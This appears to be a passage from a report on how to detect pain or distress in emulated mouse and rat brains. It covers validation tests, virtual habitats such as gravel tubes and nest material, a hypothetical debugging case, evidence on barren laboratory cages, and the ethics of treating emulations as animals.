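The method can also use measurements of behaviour, such as nest scores. Researchers could score the nests of ten live mice at six air temperatures, giving each mouse a curve of six points. They could then compare the 45 distances between pairs of live mice's curves with the ten distances between the emulated mouse's curve and those of the live mice.

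The pass mark has two problems. With few animals, the test may be too weak to detect a difference, so a bad emulation could pass. The distances are also not independent, because each mouse contributes to nine of the 45 distances between live mice, and the emulation contributes to all ten of its own. An ordinary test assumes independence, so it could fail a healthy mouse that was slightly unusual. Researchers could find out how often this happens by treating each live mouse in turn as if it were the emulation.

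By this standard, some models of single brain areas are already quite good. Feather and colleagues report that models of the mouse visual cortex reach nearly 90% of the similarity between one animal and another. The best models of one frontal area in primates fall far short of that level. Researchers could learn little about pain from a good match in the visual cortex. They would need recordings from animals with and without an injury.

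*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that no single benchmark will settle whether an emulation has succeeded. It suggests combining predictions of neural activity, tests of behaviour in a body, and experiments that switch particular neurons on or off. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes an experiment of the last kind. Researchers used a simulation of taste in flies to identify neurons that seemed to help extend the mouthparts towards sugar. When they silenced those neurons in living flies, the flies stopped extending their mouthparts. A comparable test for pain would use the emulation to predict which neurons reduce digging when a paw is inflamed, then silence those neurons in live rats with inflamed paws.

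Linssen and Koene propose a battery of tests for both the neural network and behaviour. The network tests include how often neurons fire, how regularly, and how closely in time with each other. For behaviour, they draw on standard psychological tests, which mostly suit people. Every test should be reliable (it gives similar results when repeated) and valid (it measures what it is meant to measure). A nest score could easily be reliable in an emulated mouse without being valid. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

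Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that researchers should compare an emulation's internal activity with the animal's, especially when the emulation isn't performing a task. This advice suits home-cage behaviour, which doesn't involve a task. The foundation is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to work out how to validate emulations, and Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying their fidelity.

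*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) rates 12 landmark simulations and finds that they generally model connections well but have had little validation against behaviour.

### Five habitats

The emulated rodent's habitat also affects what we can infer from a decline. The table assumes that the emulation has met the five conditions for the behaviours its habitat allows.

| Habitat | Declines that could indicate distress | Likely errors | What it means if nothing declines |
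|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | Walking and rearing | Healthy animals have little to do, so there is little to lose | Almost nothing |
| Wheel and light cycle | Running at night | Lamp on the wrong clock, stiff axle, running that still increases with practice | Recent severe inflammation is less likely; nerve injury is about as likely as before |
| Loose gravel and a tube | Weight of gravel cleared | Stones that are too heavy or sharp, a tube that is too easy to empty | Pain is less likely in a rat; in a mouse it depends on the cause |
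| Nest material and cold air | Nest score, in mice | Warm corner, no sense of cold, slippery strips, weak grip | Serious illness is less likely; mild pain remains possible |
| All of these | Any of the above, and the pattern across them | One activity replacing another, more false alarms, more parts that can fail | Most kinds of distress are less likely |

On a bare floor, an emulated rat digs nothing whether it is well or in agony. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

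$$\frac{P(\text{no digging} \mid \text{distress})}{P(\text{no digging} \mid \text{no distress})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of distress exactly where it was. A habitat in which nothing is ever dug or built can't reveal distress through digging or building, however long anyone watches. Walking is still worth recording, but live mice with nerve injuries walk about as much as healthy ones.

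A running wheel is the easiest improvement to make to the habitat, and a drop in night-time running would be a good reason to look for a fault or an injury. Normal running is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because running often recovers within days while inflamed paws are still tender.

For the gravel tube, we can put a rough number on the reassurance. Take the earlier colony, in which one rat in ten is in pain and the cut-off classifies 76% of both groups correctly. If a rat digs normally, the probability that it is in pain is

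$$\frac{0.24 \times 0.1}{0.24 \times 0.1 + 0.76 \times 0.9} \approx 0.03$$

so it falls from 10% to about 3%. With the 63% accuracy suggested by the eight-laboratory study, it falls only to about 6%. For an emulated rat, the starting figure of 10% is itself a guess, and it could be much higher for an early and faulty emulation.

Providing nest material in cold air is most useful as a test for an emulated mouse, since rats don't reliably build complex nests. A good nest would suggest that the mouse can sense cold and can plan and carry out a long series of movements, which would rule out many technical faults. It would be weaker evidence that the mouse is free of pain.

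The combined habitat shows patterns across activities. A sore paw should reduce digging more than nest building, while a faulty sense of cold should lead to a worse nest without affecting wheel running. A lamp that switches on and off at the wrong times would change when the mouse runs, though not necessarily how far. Offering a choice of activities also avoids what the Carboncopies Foundation calls a railroaded simulation, in which the surroundings are so simple that there is only one thing to do at each moment and nobody can tell whether the brain is deciding anything.

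But a mouse with a wheel may dig less because it spends the night running, so researchers would need a new baseline after adding anything. Tracking more behaviours would also produce more false alarms. If four behaviours each have an independent 5% chance of looking abnormal on a healthy night, at least one will look abnormal on $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$ of healthy nights.

### A mouse that stops nesting

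Suppose an emulated mouse lives at 20°C with plenty of paper strips, and for 30 simulated days its nest scores 4 or 5 out of 5 every morning. After a software update, the score is 1 for three mornings in a row, and the strips lie where they fell. No such mouse exists, but the Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) raises the possibility that a working copy of a small animal's brain is several years away.

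The operators could start by restoring the old software. If the animals then built nests again, the operators would know that the update had caused the decline. This would not be evidence of distress, because nest building would recover whether the update had caused pain or had just made the simulated nesting paper slippery.

A better first step is to separate the animal from its surroundings. An emulation can run the same night again with one thing changed, which is impossible with a live mouse. The operators take the state they saved before the update and combine the old and new versions in all four ways, with several runs of each. The average nest scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

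| | Old habitat | Updated habitat |
|---|---|---|
| **Old brain and body** | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| **Updated brain and body** | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Here the fault is in the brain or body, since the old mouse nests well in the new habitat. If both scores on the right were low, the habitat would be the problem. If only the bottom right score were low, the cause would be a combination of two changes that are harmless on their own, such as a slightly weaker grip and slightly smoother paper.

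The operators can then look for the change responsible. If the update made 16 changes to the brain and body, and only one of them matters, they can install half of them, see whether the mouse nests, and keep halving the group that contains the culprit. That takes four rounds. Knowing which line of code stopped the nesting still doesn't tell them whether the mouse is distressed, so they also need tests that separate the possible reasons:

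| Possible reason | Test | Result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the night many times from one saved state | Some runs produce good nests |
| Changed paper | Replay the jaw and paw movements from a good night | The strips slip or spring apart |
| Too much warmth | Map the air temperature, then cool the whole habitat | Nests return, or the strips turn up in a warm corner |
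| Shifted day and night | Plot the mouse's activity hour by hour | It builds after the morning score |
| No sense of cold | Cool the skin and record the temperature neurons | The neurons hardly respond |
| Weak grip | Give it food that it has to hold | It drops the food too |
| Time steps too long | Halve the steps | Neurons stop firing in unison and nests return |
| Training on sick or injured mice | Check the recordings, then retrain on healthy mice | Nests return |
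| Pain from the body | Silence the pain-sensing neurons | Nests return, but not after silencing other neurons |
| Illness, fear or low mood | Measure eating, exploring and preference for sugar water | Several of these change together |

Suppose the update lowered the firing threshold of many neurons, and pain-sensing neurons throughout the body now fire constantly even though the mouse is uninjured. Suppose also that silencing them brings the nests back in nearly every run, while silencing the same number of other neurons does not. The mouse also digs less, and nothing in its training could have taught it to stop building when these neurons fire. Distress would then be the best explanation for the decline, and pain would be its most likely form.

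The result would be hardest to interpret if a mouse passed every physical check, ate and explored as before, and still didn't build. The update might have damaged the circuits behind its urge to build but left it feeling no worse. The mouse might also be in a kind of distress that none of these tests detects.

### How much has to match?

Some researchers think a model needs a realistic body and surroundings before its behaviour means much. Oota and colleagues argue that behaviour comes from the continuous interaction of brain, body and environment, so neural activity alone usually can't explain it. The burrowing test partly supports this view, because how much digging hurts an inflamed paw depends on how hard each stone presses on it. A simulation that got these forces wrong could produce a decline in burrowing of the wrong size, or no decline at all.

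Live rodents dig in plastic tubes and build nests from strips of paper, so they don't need realistic surroundings. It therefore seems enough for a virtual habitat to contain the features that drive the behaviour, such as loose material to dig, cold air and darkness.

The weakness of this second view is that an animal in pain may respond to features that don't matter to a healthy one, and few experiments have varied the surroundings of injured rodents. Programmers could partly address this by adding detail until more detail makes no difference. If halving the size of the stones changes neither the healthy baseline nor the drop after an imitation injury, there is little reason to halve it again.

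On the third view, behaviour proves little unless the neural activity matches too. The sphinx is a strong argument for this. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* similarly argues that a three-rule script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) could replace the whole connectome of Eon's fly, and the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body already programmed to walk can produce a convincing step even from random signals.

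But matching neural activity is a very demanding standard. As of 2025, nobody had recorded the full brain of any organism at single-cell resolution. Linssen and Koene also note that researchers can't yet generally tell what a pattern of firing means, so even a perfect recording of a mouse's brain wouldn't by itself show which activity reflected pain.

The second view is the most convincing about the habitat, and the third about the brain, at least where training has shaped the behaviour. How much neural evidence we need depends on how the emulation works. If its digging came entirely from copied circuits, without a trained controller, a decline that met the other conditions would be fairly good evidence of distress. If a trained network sat between the brain and the paws, as in the sphinx, researchers would also need to see the copied circuits respond to an injury as the originals do in live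 rats. Recordings from the pathways that carry pain signals and the areas that control digging would be a reasonable start, and researchers wouldn't need to record from the whole brain.

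## Can a bare habitat cause distress, and what should be done without a valid measure?

Live mice and rats in barren cages are more anxious and less active than those in better-furnished ones, and they die sooner. A bare virtual habitat might distress an emulated rodent too, although some of the harm to live animals depends on having a body that can fall ill. Bare surroundings would also hide other distress, because an animal that already does very little can't do much less. Nobody has a valid measure of distress in an emulation yet, so anyone who builds an emulated rodent will have to decide how to treat it without knowing what it feels.

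### What barren cages do to live rodents

The most comprehensive evidence comes from Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*. They combined 214 studies with 6,495 mice and rats. Each study compared conventional cages, which often contain little more than food, water and bedding, with cages that also had such things as a wheel, nest material or objects to climb. For five conditions that stress makes worse in people, they compared how severe the condition was in each kind of cage:

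| Outcome | How much worse in conventional cages (SMD) | What an emulation would need to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of depression | 1.24 | Reward, learning |
| Signs of anxiety | 0.91 | Fear |
| Stroke | 0.87 | Brain tissue that can die and recover |
| Clogged arteries | 0.72 | Blood vessels |
| Cancer | 0.71 | Cells that divide |
| Death | 48% higher risk at any given time | A body that can die |

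Only about a third of the studies reported blinding, but Cait and colleagues estimate that a lack of blinding would inflate a standardised mean difference by at most 0.19. They conclude that conventional cages distress rodents enough to damage their health.

Exercise, rather than distress, could explain part of the difference. Running can slow tumour growth, and 78 of the 160 disease studies that the team sorted by type of furnishing added only a running wheel. The type of furnishing made no detectable difference, which suggests that exercise isn't the whole explanation, but only 18 studies added neither a wheel nor nest material. The results on anxiety and depression are therefore better evidence of distress than the results on tumours.

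Ratuski, Makowska and colleagues (2021) tested whether mice from ordinary cages want a better environment. Three times a week, 21 female mice could spend half an hour in a playpen made of two large cages. One cage held about 15 cm of soil or coconut fibre, and the other had a wheel, nest material and things to climb. The mice took an average of 169 seconds to enter on the first day and 13 seconds by the fourteenth.

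The mice also learned that a scraping sound on the cage lid meant the playpen was coming. In the minute after the sound, they switched between activities about 20 more times than they had before training, while 21 control mice that stayed in their cages switched about 2 more times. In the playpen, the mice spent much of their time digging, running and climbing. But the researchers offered no other place to visit, so the mice may have wanted any place outside their cages. They also got pumpkin seeds and coconut afterwards, which may explain some of the increase in switching.

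### What could carry over to an emulation

An emulated rat without blood vessels or dividing cells can't get clogged arteries or cancer, however bad its habitat is. Anxiety and depression depend more on the brain, so they are the effects most likely to appear in an emulation. Researchers could test for anxiety with current simulators. A common test uses a raised, cross-shaped platform with two walled arms and two open ones, and anxious rodents avoid the open arms. The platform is rigid, so it is far easier to simulate than soil.

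An early emulation might lack the mechanisms for depression. Chronic stress works partly through hormones and lasting changes in the brain, and a model built from wiring alone has neither. But it could be frustrated or bored from moment to moment if it had an urge to dig and nothing to dig in.

A hard virtual floor is also barer than most of the cages in these experiments. The control mice in the playpen study had wood chips, nest material and a hut, and they sometimes dug in the wood chips. If the emulation has the urges of a live rodent, a completely bare floor could be worse for it than the live evidence suggests.

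### A baseline that is already low

If the habitat itself suppresses digging, there is less digging left for an injury to suppress. In the eight-laboratory study, an inflamed paw reduced digging by about 0.7 standard deviations, a drop that 32 runs in each condition would usually detect. If dull surroundings halved an emulated rat's digging and the injury still removed the same proportion of what was left, the drop would shrink to 0.35 standard deviations, assuming the random variation between runs stayed the same. The operators would then need four times as many runs, or 128 in each condition, to detect it as reliably.

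An emulation that was in distress from its first minute would be even harder to spot, because its behaviour would be steady and anyone watching for a decline would conclude that it was well. *Using Mice to Model Human Disease* similarly argues that researchers take the baseline of live mice for granted and add their experiments on top of chronic stress. Cait and colleagues want researchers to treat conventional housing as deprivation and stop using it as the normal control.

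The operators could avoid this problem by improving the habitat and checking whether behaviour changes. In *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice*, Trevarthen, Davy and colleagues (2025) did this with 62 live female mice. They counted how often each mouse sat motionless with its eyes open for at least 15 seconds during its active phase. Mice in conventional cages did so more often than mice in larger, well-furnished ones. After three weeks, they swapped the housing of about half the mice. Mice moved to conventional cages generally became more inactive while awake, and those moved to the better cages became less so.

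The furnishings may not explain all of the difference between the groups. The researchers picked up mice in conventional cages by the tail and the others in a tunnel, which is less stressful, and they cleaned the conventional cages four times as often. An emulation would avoid both problems, because operators could put one copy of an animal on a bare floor and another on soil without handling either.

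Even then, stillness would be hard to interpret. MacLellan, Nazal and colleagues (2022), in *Waking inactivity as a welfare indicator in laboratory mice*, point out that a mouse may sit still because it is depressed, ill, bored, afraid or simply resting. Grooming is also hard to interpret, because the playpen mice rarely groomed and the control mice often did, but in *Evaluation of different types of enrichment*, mice in furnished cages groomed more than mice in conventional ones.

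A better test might be to let the emulated animal choose. Live mice will push heavy doors to reach a furnished cage, and a virtual door needs only a hinge and an adjustable weight. Operators could measure how much an emulated rat wants soil by comparing the heaviest door it will push open to reach soil with the heaviest it will push open to reach an empty room. The rat would have to visit the soil first to know what was there, and taking the soil away afterwards might leave it worse off than if it had never seen any.

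### Should an emulated rodent have a richer habitat?

Soil and nest material might prevent distress, and they would make any remaining distress easier to detect. The objections to providing them partly resemble those people have raised about live rodents. *Environmental Enrichment for Rats and Mice Housed in Laboratories* (Ratuski and Weary, 2022) examined 29 earlier reviews, about half of which included concerns about cost, extra work or more variable results. The concern about variability seems to be the weakest, because Cait and colleagues found no increase in it, and neither did an analysis of 281 studies that Ratuski and Weary cite.

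Digging was a low priority in these reviews. Eighteen recommended nest material for mice, but only one recommended burrowing, and only two recommended digging for rats. Some of the reviews may have omitted it only because they covered narrow topics. Still, someone who furnished a virtual cage from the standard advice would probably give the animals nothing to burrow in, and so miss the best-supported sign of pain.

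Three objections are stronger for emulations than for live animals:

- **Cost.** Live rats need only a bag of soil. An hour of simulated gravel could take one processor core about a month, even with softened grains.
- **Errors.** Real soil doesn't have bugs. Each simulated material adds ways for a healthy emulation to look unwell.
- **New ways to suffer.** An emulated mouse needs to feel cold before it has much reason to build a nest. Programmers who add that sense before they add nest material could create a problem that the mouse didn't have.

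The emulation may also feel nothing, in which case soil would not improve its welfare. But proof might never come. Ratuski and Weary note that open-ended calls for more research tend to delay improvements for live rodents, and that nobody has settled who must supply the evidence. An emulated rat on a bare floor could never provide evidence by digging. It seems reasonable to add the features that are easy to add now, and to add soil once the emulation shows any sign of an urge to dig.

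### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg proposes that we assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and "treat it correspondingly" (quoted by BioEdge, a bioethics news site). In Britain, this would mean applying the rules for living mice to emulated ones. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every British project on living vertebrates needs a licence and an assessment of harms and benefits. Researchers must also avoid using animals where they can, use as few as possible, and choose methods that reduce suffering.

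The rule would mean much less in the United States, where the main animal welfare law leaves out rats and mice. Even in countries with stricter laws, an emulated rodent's habitat would have the same faults as ordinary cages. If "correspondingly" means the legal minimum, the rule could permit a habitat with nothing to dig. The rule makes more sense if the word refers to what the animal needs.

One reason to build emulations is to avoid experiments on animals that can suffer, and treating emulations like live animals seems to give up that advantage. Sandberg's answer, in his interview with Ars Technica, is that programmers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, creating "virtual painkillers" far better than real ones. This would allow many experiments that don't need pain. It would not help a bored or frustrated animal, and it might not stop pain that comes from faulty connections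 deep in the brain.

The rule also allows for exceptions. Sandberg told Ars Technica that if the electrical activity inside an emulation looked nothing like the real animal's, this would suggest the simulation was not close at all. That is a fair reason to doubt that the emulation has the animal's experiences, but it could still have experiences of its own. Philosophers such as Thomas Metzinger worry that engineering errors could themselves cause suffering, and we might expect this in a badly distorted emulation of a rat brain. If the activity looks odd, the operators should therefore keep the precautions in place, stop the run and investigate.

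### Chomanski on vulnerability

Suppose we knew how to stop emulations from suffering needlessly. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that creating them would still raise a moral problem, because they would be so completely in their makers' power. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, by which B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

1. B lacks something it needs to flourish.
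2. B can get it only from A.
3. A is free to withhold it.

Only its programmers can give an emulated rat the soil it wants to dig in, and nothing obliges them to. A live laboratory rat also depends on its keepers for soil, so the difference is partly one of degree. But programmers can also rewind an emulated rat, copy it without limit or rewrite its brain, which nobody can do to a live one.

Chomanski thinks whether creating such a being is acceptable depends on how its makers are likely to behave. He imagines a genie that can save stray kittens and puppies, which would otherwise die before they could feel anything, by giving them to families as pets. Accepting the offer would be fine if everyone were just, but terrible if people enjoyed cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, so the answer depends on whether institutions make it in their interest to treat the animals well.

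He doubts that ethics committees would be enough, because there is little solid evidence of how well they protect anyone. For human emulations, he prefers competing protection agencies that the emulations could hire and leave. An emulated rat couldn't hire an agency, so he suggests letting people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages.

As Chomanski admits, this would give those people a financial interest in finding abused emulations, and therefore in abuse occurring. He suggests that companies selling liability insurance to the makers might limit the problem. He also worries that countries could compete for research by weakening their definitions of abuse. More fundamentally, a court would need evidence of harm. Chomanski's argument about vulnerability assumes that we could tell when an emulation suffers, but we can't tell this for an emulated rat.

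Metzinger would ban all research on artificial consciousness. Chomanski objects that a ban would give up the benefits and might push the work to less scrupulous people. Chomanski also discusses the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on details inside neurons that emulations leave out. If Mandelbaum is right, an emulated rat might behave normally but feel nothing.

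### An early emulation with nothing to dig

Neither Sandberg nor Chomanski discusses digging, but their arguments apply fairly clearly to an emulated rat on a hard floor. Under Sandberg's rule, its operators should assume that it wants to dig unless they have good evidence that it doesn't. If they can't simulate soil all the time, they could imitate the playpen by loading a box of gravel for half an hour at a time. Slow computation would not bore the rat, because its emulation would slow down along with the gravel.

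**Running time.** Any limit should count the hours the rat experiences. If the operators left it running at ten times real speed from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, it would spend 25 days on the bare floor. Trevarthen and colleagues saw the effects of barren housing within about that time, and the effects may start much sooner. A limit of an hour or so per run would match the time live rats spend in a bare cage with the gravel tube. The operators could then pause the rat and save its state, which seems much less serious than killing a live rat because the emulation can be resumed later. BioEdge raises the harder question of whether deleting copies is acceptable as long as an identical one survives.

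Imitating an injury to see whether the rat digs less would risk causing pain for nothing if the rat has only a hard floor, where it can't dig anyway. Once it has gravel, the operators should keep the injury signals on for as short a time as they can. If 32 copies each had an inflamed paw for ten simulated days, as in the live experiments, that would add up to 320 days of possible pain. Switching the signals on only for a one-hour digging test would cut this to 32 hours. An hour may be too short for the full effect to develop, but the operators could start with an hour and lengthen the test only if they found no effect.

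Chomanski's argument suggests that operators shouldn't enforce these limits alone, since they would often gain from longer runs and stronger input. An outside inspector or insurer could check the number of copies, how many hours each one ran and how often its pain-sensing neurons fired. The simulator can record all of this automatically, and the inspector or insurer could find that a laboratory had broken the rules without first settling whether the rat feels anything.
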